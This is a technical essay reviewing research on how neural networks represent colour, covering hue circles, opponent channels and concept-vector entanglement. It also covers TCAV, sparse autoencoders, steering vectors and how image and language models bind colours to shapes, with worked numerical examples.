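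Networks trained without colour words provide better evidence. *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* reports that a network can represent colour categories after learning only to name objects in photographs. In *Beyond Color Geometry*, Igali and Shamoi (2026) compared eleven image encoders with a model of how people name colours. The model draws on a survey of 2,496 people and has 86 overlapping categories, so a colour can be partly red and partly dark red. The researchers showed each encoder 330 standard colour samples, rendered as shaded spheres, and correlated the distances between its vectors for the samples with the distances between the samples' category memberships.

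The best match came from two masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of images and never see any text. Their correlation was 0.67, compared with at most 0.58 for the other nine encoders, five of which had learned from images with captions. Part of any such match reflects which colours look alike, so Igali and Shamoi also controlled for distance in CIELAB, a colour space designed so that equal distances look about equally different. The correlations then fell to about 0.46 for the masked autoencoders and at most 0.28 for the rest.

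This is evidence against language as the main source of colour categories in image encoders, but it is weaker than it looks from the numbers. The hue, saturation and intensity of the pixels define the 86 categories, so a network that learns to restore pixels may match them for that reason alone. Controlling for CIELAB would not rule out this explanation.

The training images may also matter. In *Color in Visual-Language Models*, Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025) looked for colour-selective neurons in CLIP's image encoder by taking the image patches that activated each neuron most and measuring how much its activation dropped when they turned the patches grey. The number of these neurons that preferred each hue followed how often the hue appears in ImageNet photographs, with a correlation of 0.965. If a network has many neurons for some hues and few for others, we should expect an uneven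 loop.

### What "red" means on a circle

If hue lies on a circle, the network needs at least a plane to represent it, because no single direction contains all the information about hue. "Red" is then a region of that plane.

Suppose hue is an angle, with red at 0 degrees, and a colour's distance from the centre shows how vivid it is. A vivid orange at 30 degrees scores 0.87 on the red direction, while a red half as vivid scores only 0.5. Any threshold low enough to include the dull red would therefore also include the orange. Picking out the hues within 30 degrees of red at any vividness takes two directions, such as yellow at 60 degrees and magenta at −60. A colour scores above 0 on a direction if its hue is within 90 degrees of it. These ranges overlap only between −30 and 30 degrees, so a colour is red exactly when it scores above 0 on both directions.

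The circle also changes the effect of steering. Green lies at 120 degrees, or (−0.5, 0.87). Adding the red vector, (1, 0), gives (0.5, 0.87), which is yellow. Adding red to cyan gives (0, 0), which has no hue. Turning green into red requires removing the green as well as adding the red. This complicates the earlier test of adding the red vector to a green object. On a circle, the output for "green" should fall just because the object has moved towards yellow.

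The concept vector for red is still useful on a circle of colours, because it points to the middle of the red region. Orange and pink also score high on it because they are next to red on the circle, not because they were mixed into the vector by accident.

### Opponent channels

The idea that colour codes contain contrast is much older than neural networks. In the 19th century, the physiologist Ewald Hering proposed that vision works with opposed pairs of colours, red against green and blue against yellow. Hanover College's teaching material on vision describes brain cells that fit this theory. One colour in a pair excites such a cell and the other inhibits it, and the pairs are never red with yellow or green with blue.

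A red–green opponent channel is a single number that is positive for red and negative for green. A vector for red in this channel means "not green" even if the negative examples are grey, because grey lies at 0, between red and green. This contrast is built into the code, whereas in the idealised calculation it came from subtracting the average. A red–green channel and a blue–yellow channel can serve as the two axes of a plane, so opponent coding is compatible with a hue circle. They differ only in which colours lie opposite each other. Hering's scheme puts green opposite red, with a cosine similarity of −1, while the HSV wheel puts cyan opposite red, and the cosine similarity between red and green is −0.5.

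Activations can't be negative after a ReLU, so a network needs two neurons for each opponent channel, one for each side. *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes* (2026) shows how such pairs can arise from the statistics of natural colours. Its model has to build each colour in a scene by adding a few vectors from a small set. With six vectors, it learned red, green, blue, yellow, black and white. The two vectors in an opponent pair were never active together, but red and yellow could be, which presumably produces orange. The model therefore uses six separate directions and still represents every hue in between.

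Image networks develop something similar. *Color Representation in CNNs* (Rafegas and Vanrell, 2017) measured what individual neurons respond to and distinguished three stages. The earliest layer had a few opponent axes, neurons beyond it preferred particular hues from all around the colour circle, and neurons in deeper layers responded to colours combined with shapes. *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning* (2020) found a main axis of green against magenta, rather than Hering's red against green. Green and magenta are opposite on the HSV wheel, so these networks seem to follow the geometry of pixel values more than that of the human eye.

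GoogLeNet, the network with the neuron for cats and cars, also starts with neurons that detect a change between nearly opposite colours, such as blue and yellow. From its fourth layer on, many colour neurons instead compare a colour with the absence of colour. The same layer has neurons that respond to black-and-white images and are inhibited by nearly all colours. A network can therefore have a separate code for "no colour", which matters for the idea of using colourless objects as negative examples.

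### Colour in models that only read text

A language model never receives pixels, so any colour circle it has must come from how people write about colours. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) found that text-only models partly reproduce the layout of colours in CIELAB, and that larger models do so better. Simple statistics about which words occur together also captured some of this layout. It took up only a few dimensions of the models' vectors for colour words.

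Modell and colleagues examined a text-embedding model from OpenAI, which turns each text into a vector with 3,072 entries. They gave it sentences about objects in many colours, using colour names from a large online survey but leaving out pale colours and names taken from things such as fruits. The vectors lay roughly on a loop, in the order red, purple, blue, green, yellow, orange and back to red. If colours were encoded as separate directions, all equally dissimilar, there would be no such order. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that colours in the language model Llama-3.1-8B lie on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it and lightness as another dimension.

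Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) are more sceptical in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*. They gave six models thousands of colour descriptions, such as "dark green", and compared the similarities between the models' vectors with distances in CIELAB. Their score is 1 if the two patterns agree perfectly and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For samples of 122 English descriptions, the five text-only models' scores peaked at 0.20 to 0.26, mostly in the earliest layers, and fell to between 0.08 and 0.17 by the last. Agreement between languages was higher, at 0.56 to 0.71 in the first layer across all six models. The researchers conclude that the models learn a geometry of colour language that is partly shared between languages but only weakly related to perception.

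Even the weak agreement may have little to do with a colour circle. In three of the five models it peaked at layer 0, which contains only the vectors for the words. "Dark green" and "light green" have similar vectors there because they share the word "green", and the colours they describe are similar too. This would produce some agreement even if the vectors for "green", "red" and "blue" were all equally different from one another. Shared words would also explain why the peak was three to four times as high for descriptions with a basic colour word as for those without one, such as "shark skin".

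Colour could still be encoded as a circle despite a low score, because the comparison uses the whole vector and colour may occupy only a few of its dimensions, as Abdou and colleagues found. In fact, Loyola and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the sixth layer of Mistral-7B that distinguished warm from cool colours with 96.7% accuracy. The order of the hues in a loop seems to be stronger evidence for a circular code than the low overall score is against it.

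### One curve or many directions?

Language models also use circles to represent concepts other than colour. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year as points on circles. It also showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for calculations such as finding the day two days after Monday.

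Separate directions can still describe such a curve if there are enough of them. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in a line of text. The average activation vectors for counts from 1 to 150 formed a rippled curve, and six dimensions accounted for 95% of their variation. The researchers also found ten directions that each responded to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55. Two or three neighbouring directions were active at a time, and their sum followed the curve closely. The two descriptions are equivalent here. The curve is simpler, but researchers have to know what to look for to find it, while an automatic method can find the directions.

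That method is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned set. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 directions on points from a circle. The SAEs spread their directions around the circle, each covering its own arc, so each sum needs fewer directions. Two directions at right angles could describe every point exactly if negative weights were allowed, but most points would need both. With 24 evenly spaced directions, one is always within 7.5 degrees of any point, and using it alone misses at most 1.7% of the point's squared length.

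Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs trained on Llama-3.1-8B split each curve in the model's representations into many partly redundant directions. An SAE could therefore return separate directions for "crimson", "scarlet" and "orange-red" even if the model encodes hue continuously, so finding such directions is not evidence that the model itself encodes colours separately.

Researchers can also mistake separate states for a continuous shape. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the points between weekdays on the circle represent anything in a model. They moved the activation for a weekday around the circle in small, equal steps at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B. The later layers barely reacted near each day and changed quickly in between, as if there were seven separate states. Moving halfway to the next day did not represent a later time of day either.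 It changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large step in another direction changed it by one to two hours. In natural text, the activations formed seven clusters after the researchers removed the effect of the preceding words.

Gupta and colleagues leave colour for future work and note that weekdays may be especially likely to look discrete. Unlike weekdays, colours have values in between, such as orange between red and yellow. In image encoders, the hundred hues used by Savietto and colleagues filled the loop, so the intermediate points correspond to real inputs. It is less clear what later layers do with these points. Bhalla and colleagues found that Llama's answers changed smoothly as they moved its activations between values of a concept, including in a colour-naming task. But Gupta and colleagues also got smooth changes for weekdays when they intervened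 at layer 28, close to the output, and got steps only when they intervened early. One could test colour by moving an early activation from red to yellow in small steps and asking the model for the colour each time. If the code is continuous, the model should answer "orange" around the middle. Because colour words are themselves discrete, one would also have to check whether the activations in later layers move steadily or jump from one colour to the next.

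## When does one vector carry two concepts at once?

On a colour circle, a vector for red also responds to orange because the two hues are neighbours. In a combined encoding, the vector also responds to an otherwise unrelated concept that often occurs with red, such as triangles.

More formally, let v be the vector found for red, a⁺ the activation vector of an example with triangles, and a⁻ that of an example without them. Nicolson and colleagues call v entangled with triangles if

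v·a⁺ > v·a⁻

for every such pair of examples. Even the lowest-scoring triangle must therefore score above the highest-scoring example without one. Real vectors will rarely meet such a strict condition, so the researchers compared the distributions of the scores, and also the cosine similarity between the vectors for red and for triangles.

### Three sets of pictures

Nicolson and colleagues trained the same type of network on three versions of the simple Elements images. In E1, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely. In E2, only triangles could be red, but triangles could also be green or blue. In E3, only triangles could be red and all triangles had to be red, so the two properties always occurred together.

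In E1, the vectors for red and triangle had no positive similarity. In E2, their similarity was slightly positive, and in E3 it was nearly as high as the similarity between two vectors for the same concept.

However, the probe sets changed along with each network's training images, because the researchers generated both by the same rules. In E2, for instance, the positive examples for red contained only red triangles. The similarity could therefore come from the network, the probe set or both.

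### A model with seven numbers

A simple model shows the effect that the probe set alone can have. Suppose a layer has one number for each colour and one for each shape, in the order (red, green, blue | triangle, square, circle, plus). A red triangle is (1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0). The layer represents colour and shape with separate numbers, and all allowed colour-shape pairs are equally frequent.

E2 allows nine pairs: the red triangle, and green and blue in each of the four shapes. The average of everything that is not red is (0, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4). Subtracting this from the red triangle gives the difference of means for red, and the same procedure gives the vector for triangles. Multiplied up to whole numbers, they are

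red: (4, −2, −2 | 3, −1, −1, −1)

triangle: (2, −1, −1 | 6, −2, −2, −2)

Their dot product is 36 and their squared lengths are 36 and 54, so their cosine similarity is 36 / √(36 × 54), or 0.82. A third of the red vector's squared length comes from the shape numbers. The similarity depends on the frequencies, and would be 0.94 if the three colours, rather than the nine pairs, were equally common.

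A least-squares readout instead uses the weights that best predict the label "red" from the activations, or the smallest such weights if several sets do equally well. It gives (2, −1, −1 | 0, 0, 0, 0) for red and (0, 0, 0 | 3, −1, −1, −1) for triangles, with a cosine similarity of 0. The red readout puts no weight on shape because the negative examples include green and blue triangles, and a readout that counted triangles as evidence for red would make errors on them.

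E3 leaves out those triangles, so the labels "red" and "triangle" apply to exactly the same objects. Any method that learns from labels and activations must therefore return the same vector for both labels. Here the difference of means and the least-squares readout both give (6, −3, −3 | 6, −2, −2, −2).

| | Allowed pairs | Measured similarity of red and triangle | Difference of means | Least squares |
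|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 12 | Not positive | 0 | 0 |
| E2 | 9 | Slightly positive | 0.82 | 0 |
| E3 | 7 | Close to that of a concept with itself | 1 | 1 |

The choice of method therefore matters as long as some examples show one concept without the other. If none do, no method can separate the two concepts without new examples.

The measured similarity in E2 lies between the two predictions, which is plausible for the linear classifiers that Nicolson and colleagues used. Adding a penalty on large weights to the least-squares readout moves its direction towards the difference of means as the penalty grows. Noise in the activations has a similar effect.

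In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) found a comparable difference in ResNet-50, the network trained on ImageNet photographs. The average cosine similarity between vectors for different objects was 0.21 with the difference of means and 0.09 with classifiers. As they added examples, the difference-of-means vectors became more similar to one another, while the classifier vectors tended to become less so. With few examples, however, the two methods produced surprisingly similar vectors for the same object. A classifier for red, for example, can learn to ignore triangles only if it sees enough triangles that are not red.

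### Why accuracy does not reveal it

Both red vectors for E2 classify every allowed object correctly. The table shows their scores, including those for a red square, which E2 never contains.

| Vector for red | Red triangle | Green triangle | Green square | Red square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 7 | 1 | −3 | 3 |
| Least squares | 2 | −1 | −1 | 2 |

With a threshold of 2.5, the difference of means accepts the red triangle and rejects everything else in E2. The extra meaning appears only when we compare objects of the same colour. The difference of means scores a green triangle 4 points above a green square, while the least-squares readout scores them equally.

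Comparing all triangles with all other objects is not a valid test for a combined encoding, because even a vector with no information about shape would pass it. The least-squares readout gives triangles an average score of 0 and other objects −1 only because a third of the triangles are red.

This weakens one of the results of Nicolson and colleagues. In E1, pictures of triangles scored about the same as random pictures on the red vector, but in E2 and E3 they scored higher. Nicolson and colleagues took this difference as evidence of entanglement. But a pure vector for red should also produce this difference in E2, so the similarity between the two vectors is better evidence.

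### A score for a colour the network may not use

A combined encoding can mislead anyone who uses the vector to explain a network's decisions. Nicolson and colleagues calculated TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles", which depends only on texture and shape. In the E1 network, only stripes and triangles had high scores in several layers, but in the E2 network, red did too. However, 2,374 of the 5,000 test images contained striped triangles, and the E2 network misclassified none of them. The researchers concluded that the network probably doesn't use red for this class, and that the similarity between the vectors had produced red's high score.

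The model with seven numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the output for "striped triangles" rises with the triangle number and doesn't depend on the colour numbers. The difference of means for red includes +3 for triangles, so moving along it raises the output for every picture, and red gets a TCAV score of 1. Moving along the least-squares readout leaves the output unchanged. Because TCAV doesn't measure the size of the effect, even a small triangle component can produce a high score, which may be why a slight similarity between the vectors was enough.

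The absence of errors is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Presumably, hundreds of the 2,374 images contained striped triangles only in green or blue, so the network can recognise the class without red. Red may still raise its output for the class. Every red object in E2 is a triangle, so a network that used red as a clue would not make any additional errors. A better test would be to recolour a striped square from green to red. If this consistently raises the output for "striped triangles", the network uses red.

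TCAV can also give false alarms when concepts do not co-occur. In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) used pictures of red or green bars, where the class depended only on whether the bars were vertical or horizontal. Colour was independent of orientation, and the network did not rely on it. Colour still had a significant score in two of three layers, though its effects were smaller than those of orientation. Such a false alarm is less likely in the Elements experiment, because red had no high score in E1.

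### Photographs, faces and text

Researchers can't control which things occur together in photographs. The resemblance between the ImageNet vectors for "hedge" and "sidewalk" probably came from the roadside hedges in the probe set. The cause is harder to judge for "sidewalk" and "road" because the two look alike and also tend to appear in the same scene.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested how well a vector can detect an object from its usual surroundings and other correlated features. For example, they trained a classifier on 50 pictures with horses and 50 without. They then collected 50 more pictures without horses that the classifier had mislabeled as having them, and trained a second classifier to distinguish these from the original 50 without horses. Although none of its training pictures contained a horse, the second classifier could still detect horses. Across 148 kinds of object,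 classifiers trained without the object averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for those trained with it.

The two vectors for each object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. The researchers take this as a sign that ordinary vectors rely heavily on spurious correlations. They are probably right, but 0.62 may overstate the problem because both classifiers used the same negative examples, which can make vectors similar, as in the skin lesion experiment. Some of the wrongly accepted pictures may also have shown things that resemble the object, as a cow resembles a horse.

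A second test does not have these problems. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds of the test pictures with random ones, accuracy fell from 83% to 55% for ordinary classifiers and from 80% to 54% for the difference of means, where guessing would give 50%. Some of the drop may be because pasted backgrounds look unnatural. But accuracy fell only from 63% to 59% for vectors trained to mark the object's position, which was the best result on the altered pictures.

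Erogullari and colleagues computed difference-of-means vectors for the CelebA face dataset. The vectors for "smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open" were highly similar, as one would expect, since these labels often occur together. I hesitate to call this an error, because a smile lifts the cheeks and often opens the mouth, so the three labels may partly describe the same thing.

Neckties and moustaches are separate things, but both occur mostly on men. When Erogullari and colleagues added the necktie vector to the activations of an image-generating network, the people in the pictures got moustaches and glasses as well as neckties.

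Removing a vector can do similar damage. In another experiment, Erogullari and colleagues trained a network to recognise blond hair after adding a timestamp to 40% of the blond pictures and 0.5% of the others. They also put a white box in half of the pictures with a timestamp and 10% of those without. A timestamp vector computed as a difference of means should therefore contain 0.4 times the code for the box. It presumably contains even more of the code for blond hair, since most of the timestamps were on blond pictures. Subtracting the vector made the network slightly better at classifying pictures with timestamps, but significantly reduced its accuracy on clean pictures. The researchers attribute this drop to the loss of other concepts in the vector.

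Vectors for steering language models have the same problem. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the difference of means tends to mix several concepts, including stylistic ones, which makes its effects hard to predict. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* cites a case in which steering a model towards positive sentiment also made it less likely to refuse harmful requests.

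### Red on the left

A vector can also encode where in the picture the concept appears, because it has separate weights for each position in the layer's grid. If the example pictures show red objects only on the left, the vector may mean "red on the left".

To detect this, Nicolson and colleagues arrange the weights back into the grid and calculate the length of the piece at each position:

S(h, w) = √(Σ v(h, w, d)²)

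Here h and w give the position, and the sum runs over the channels d. The results are called spatial norms. For example, if a vector has the weights (3, −3) on the left and (0, 0) on the right, its spatial norms are 4.2 and 0. Averaging the weights would give 0 on both sides and hide the difference. Parts of the picture where the norm is close to 0 contribute almost nothing to the TCAV score.

When the example pictures had red objects on only one side, the norms were high on that side. The norms averaged over 30 vectors were even when the objects appeared everywhere. In ImageNet, however, each vector for stripes had an uneven pattern that depended on the random negative examples, so a single vector may by chance give more weight to some part of the picture.

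Sometimes a network's output also depends on location. The researchers trained another network on classes such as "striped triangles on the left". For this class, the vectors for stripes and triangles on the left had high TCAV scores, while those for the right often scored no differently from random vectors. The difference was much smaller in a transformer.

Other cases are less clear. In the skin lesion pictures, the vector for dark borders had high norms mainly at the top. Nicolson and colleagues suspected that the examples were lopsided, so they flipped pictures at random and made new vectors. The new vectors were more accurate, but their norms were only slightly more even. The examples apparently caused some of the unevenness, but the network itself also seems to encode dark borders unevenly.

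Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that vectors for "building" often relied on the upper corners of the photo. They suspect the corners help detect sky, and so help tell whether it was taken outdoors. Requiring the same weights at every position made this reliance on corners much less common.

### Is the vector wrong, or the network?

If the network keeps two concepts apart and only the examples mix them, a vector that encodes both is flawed. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) deliberately created this situation. They trained a skin lesion classifier on pictures without microscope lenses, then tested it on pictures in which an artificial lens appeared mainly with melanoma. They raised the correlation between the lens and melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94.

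The network could not have learned to associate lenses with melanoma. Still, the more the two were correlated in the test pictures, the more important the lens appeared when measured with a linear probe. In the last two layers, its share of the total importance rose to as much as 12%, about twice an equal share among the 18 concepts and classes tested. Its importance was also substantial when measured with concept vectors, though less consistently. These results make sense because a probe can predict the lens from the network's response to melanoma.

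Rane and colleagues' own method, ICON, gave the lens less than 1%. It estimates how much of the variation in a layer each concept and class explains when all of them are analyzed together. If two of them could explain the same variation, ICON assigns it to the one that contributes more. The researchers acknowledge that this rule is a convention, because the data can't determine how to divide shared variation. In E3, the rule would assign all the variation shared by red and triangle to just one of them.

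In other cases, the network has learned the association. Rane and colleagues trained a network to recognise binge drinkers from brain scans. It was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and using ICON they found signs that it relied mainly on the person's sex. When they retrained it on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, its accuracy fell to 53%. A vector for "binge drinker" that also encoded sex would describe the first network correctly, even though it would describe binge drinkers poorly.

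A network can also give two concepts overlapping directions without confusing them. In the text network of Prieto and colleagues, the directions for "December" and "Christmas" overlapped, and no two months had directions at right angles. Yet a linear readout recovered which months a passage mentioned almost perfectly, accounting for 98% of the variation. A high cosine similarity between two such directions would accurately reflect how the network arranges them, but it would not mean that the network can't tell the concepts apart.

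A researcher can find out which case applies by changing one concept and leaving the rest of the picture alone. In E2, they could paint a green triangle red and record how the activations change. The shape stays the same, so in the model with seven numbers the change is (1, −1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0), with no triangle part. If the change in the real network consistently points partly towards "triangle", the network itself has linked red with triangles. If it doesn't, the triangle part of the red vector came from the examples. In E3, the same test would mean painting a green or blue triangle red, or making a red square, and the network has never seen most of these objects. Its response would show whether the layer can still register colour and shape separately, but not how the layer treats them in the pictures it was trained on.

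## How does a network record which colour belongs to which shape?

A sum of property vectors describes a single object completely, but with two objects it doesn't record which colour belongs to which shape. Suppose a layer has one number each for red, blue, square and circle, in that order.

| Scene | Square | Circle | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square, blue circle | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
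| Blue square, red circle | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |

The sums are the same, so no later layer can tell the scenes apart. Choosing different directions for the four properties wouldn't help, because the order of addition never matters. This is called the binding problem. The Elements network must have solved it somehow, since it recognised combinations such as striped triangles almost without error.

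### Separate codes, slots and products

The simplest solution is a separate code for each pair of colour and shape, as in the first of Thorpe's codes. However, this takes many codes, and nothing the network learns about red squares carries over to red circles.

Another solution is to tie the codes to position, with one set of directions for the object on the left and another for the object on the right. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, a survey of such mechanisms, write this as

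r = Ax + By

where x and y are the vectors of the two objects, and the fixed matrices A and B move them into different "slots". The slots can share neurons. If A and B are random and the layer is wide, the two sets of directions are nearly at right angles, and the price is some extra interference.

With slots, however, red has two vectors, A·red and B·red, which Wattenberg and Viégas call echo features. A researcher looking for a single red direction may find either one or a mixture of the two. The direction that best detects red may also work poorly for changing the network's behaviour, because a classifier can use both echoes while the later layers rely mostly on one.

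The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a third solution in 1990, the tensor product. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) describes it in terms of fillers and roles, such as the number 3 in the role of numerator. Each filler vector is multiplied by its role vector, and the products are added up. Here the colours can be the fillers and the shapes the roles. Let red be (1, 1) and blue (1, −1), and let square be (1, 1) and circle (1, −1). Multiplying each entry of the colour by each entry of the shape gives a table with two rows and two columns:

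| Object or scene | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Blue circle | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |
| **Both together** | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Blue square | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| Red circle | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| **Both together** | (2, 0) | (0, −2) |

The two scenes now differ. To find the colour of the square, we take the dot product of each row with the vector for square, (1, 1). The first scene gives (2, 2), which is twice red, and the second gives (2, −2), which is twice blue. This readout works because the vectors for square and circle are at right angles. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) notes that suitable readout vectors exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent.

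If the vectors were (1, 0) and (0, 1) instead, each pair would have its own entry in the table, so the code with one neuron per pair is a special case of the tensor product. But colour and shape vectors with 1,000 entries each would need a table of a million numbers, so most later versions compress the table and accept some error.

In 2024, Wattenberg and Viégas judged the evidence for such tensor products in real networks to be mixed. Two newer papers are more positive. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* reports that sums of tensor products approximate the representations in neural networks. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) reports recovering which colour was on which square of a game board from a network's activations, using one learned vector for each square and one for each colour.

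### Identity tags

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found a fourth solution in language models. They gave LLaMA-30B short texts stating, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and then asked about one of the two people. They proposed that the model adds one tag to its activations for "Alice" and "France", and another to those for "Bob" and "Thailand". The model can then answer by finding the country whose tag matches the person's.

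To test this, they estimated the difference between the second tag and the first by averaging over many texts. They then added this difference to the activations for the first country and subtracted it from those for the second. This should swap the tags without changing the countries.

| Tags swapped on | Correct about first person | Correct about second person |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99% | 100% |
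| Countries | 0% | 3% |
| People | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. The tags also seem largely independent of the subject matter. In texts with three people, where guessing would give 33% accuracy, the model was 88% accurate with tags estimated from the same task and 71% accurate with tags from a task about coloured shapes. Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model from two families, but they also found a question-answering task for which the model used a different mechanism.

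Tags work only if each word keeps its own activation vector. Suppose a network tags red and square with t₁, tags blue and circle with t₂, and adds all the vectors together. The total is red + blue + square + circle + 2t₁ + 2t₂, and swapping the colours doesn't change it. A network that compresses a scene into a single vector therefore can't record which colour belongs to which shape by adding tags.

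Wattenberg and Viégas warn that tags are a problem for anyone who tries to assign a meaning to every direction, because a tag links two things without describing either. They suggest that tags could even be effectively random from one text to the next, as long as the tags within a text differ enough. Methods that look for directions with a consistent meaning might then miss the tags, or return directions that correspond to nothing in the input or output.

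The tags in Feng and Steinhardt's experiments can't be that random, or the differences between them would have averaged out to almost nothing. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found that part of the activations encodes the order in which people and things appear in the text, and that changing this part changes the binding. A tag may therefore mean something like "mentioned first", which a probe for red or square would not reveal.

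In models that process images, position can serve as the tag that links a colour to its shape. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, gave Qwen2-VL-7B an image of four objects in a two-by-two grid and asked for the colour of one shape. The model seems to work out where the shape is and then fetch the colour from that place. It does this through attention, the mechanism by which one word or image patch draws information from others. When the researchers swapped the position signals of two objects in layers 21 to 28, the model named the colour of the wrong object 93–99% of the time, depending on the positions. Swapping them in earlier layers had far less effect.

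### Thirty-six coloured shapes

Savietto and colleagues, who found that the vectors for a hundred hues formed a warped loop, also made vectors for whole coloured shapes in the same three models. They drew each of the 36 combinations of six colours and six shapes alone on a white background, in 81 positions, then calculated averaged vectors as they had for the hues.

The 36 vectors behaved as if each were the sum of a colour part and a shape part. The similarity between two vectors depended on whether their objects shared a colour, a shape or neither, but hardly at all on which colour or shape it was. If the two parts were equally long, the six colours equally far apart and the six shapes equally far apart, the vectors for objects that share one property would have a cosine similarity of 0.4, and those for objects that share none would have −0.2. In Gemma, same-colour pairs and same-shape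 pairs formed separate clusters, so one part is probably longer than the other.

Savietto and colleagues then used vectors to change what the models reported. An image reaches the language model as 256 vectors, roughly one per patch. To turn concept A into concept B, they changed each of these vectors h to

h′ = h − (h·v_A)v_A + (h·v_A)v_B

This removes as much of A as the patch contains and adds the same amount of B. When A was the vector for red and B was the vector for blue, Qwen described a photograph of a red rose as showing a blue one.

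They tested this systematically on 60 photographs, ten for each of six colours, trying to change each colour into each of the others. They also tried to change whole coloured shapes in synthetic scenes, and counted a change as a success only if the model reported the new object, stopped reporting the old one and still reported a third object that shared neither colour nor shape with them. The table compares the averaged vectors with those from trained classifiers.

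| What changes | Vectors | Qwen | InternVL | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, photographs | Classifier | 3.7% | 61.1% | 3.7% |
| | Classifier, simplified | 32.2% | 92.0% | 16.3% |
| | Average | 84.7% | 88.4% | 95.7% |
| Colour and shape, synthetic scenes | Classifier | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| | Classifier, simplified | 44.2% | 46.8% | 17.9% |
| | Average | 78.1% | 35.9% | 75.3% |

The colour results are impressive because the vectors came from plain synthetic shapes with a single shade per colour. Changing only the shape in photographs was much less successful. The averaged vectors worked in 20% of cases in Qwen, 1% in InternVL and 26% in Gemma. Savietto and colleagues suggest that real objects often have poorly defined shapes.

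The classifiers failed at steering even though they detected the coloured shapes with at least 98% accuracy. A second type of classifier, which averaged over all patches, was only 88% accurate in Qwen, but its vectors changed the object in 53.5% of cases. This fits the earlier distinction between a filter, which detects a concept, and a pattern, which is the change the concept produces.

### Overlap and errors

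Savietto and colleagues also tested whether models make more mistakes when objects have similar vectors. They showed the models pictures of between 2 and about 40 coloured shapes and asked, for example, whether there was a purple heart. For each picture, they took the highest cosine similarity between the vector for the purple heart and that of any other object present. They grouped the pictures by this similarity and calculated the accuracy in each group.

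| Correlation between similarity and accuracy | Qwen | InternVL | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object present | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.97 |
| Object absent | −0.83 | −0.88 | −0.69 |

When similar objects were present, the models more often missed a purple heart that was there and more often reported one that wasn't. The second error resembles the illusory conjunctions people experience when they see a crowded scene too briefly. For example, they might combine the purple of a star with the shape of a heart.

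It is less clear that the vectors explain these errors. The similarities depend almost entirely on shared colours and shapes, so a high similarity mostly means that the picture contains something purple or heart-shaped. Recording whether any object shares a property with the target might predict the errors just as well. Correlations between group averages also tend to be much higher than correlations between individual answers. A stricter test would use only pictures in which every other object shares exactly one property with the target, and check whether the remaining differences in similarity predict mistakes.

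### A sum or a conjunction?

A vector for "red square" can be the sum of the vectors for red and square, or it can represent a conjunction, which is present only when one object is both red and square. The table shows how two such directions would score single objects.

| Direction | Red square | Red circle | Blue square | Blue circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Conjunction | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

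With a threshold of 1.5, the sum also picks out red squares perfectly, so accuracy on single objects can't distinguish it from the conjunction, but scenes with two objects can. A red circle next to a blue square and a red square next to a blue circle both score 2 on the sum, while the conjunction gives 0 for the first scene and 1 for the second.

We can also test the vectors themselves by calculating

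d = v(red square) − v(red circle) − v(blue square) + v(blue circle)

If all four are plain sums, everything cancels and d is zero. In the tensor product example, d is the table with rows (0, 0) and (0, 4), which is also the difference between the two scenes in that example. Whenever a network represents a scene by adding the vectors of its objects, d is the difference between the vectors for "red square and blue circle" and "red circle and blue square".

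Savietto and colleagues suggest that binding in these models is additive, because averaged vectors steered two of the models best. But they intervened while the image was still divided into patches, which keep the objects apart. A patch with a red square in it contains both red and square, so even a plain sum can single it out. The third object in their test also shared no property with the first. A red circle would have been a harder control, because its patches should score about 0.4 on the vector for "red square" and might therefore turn partly blue.

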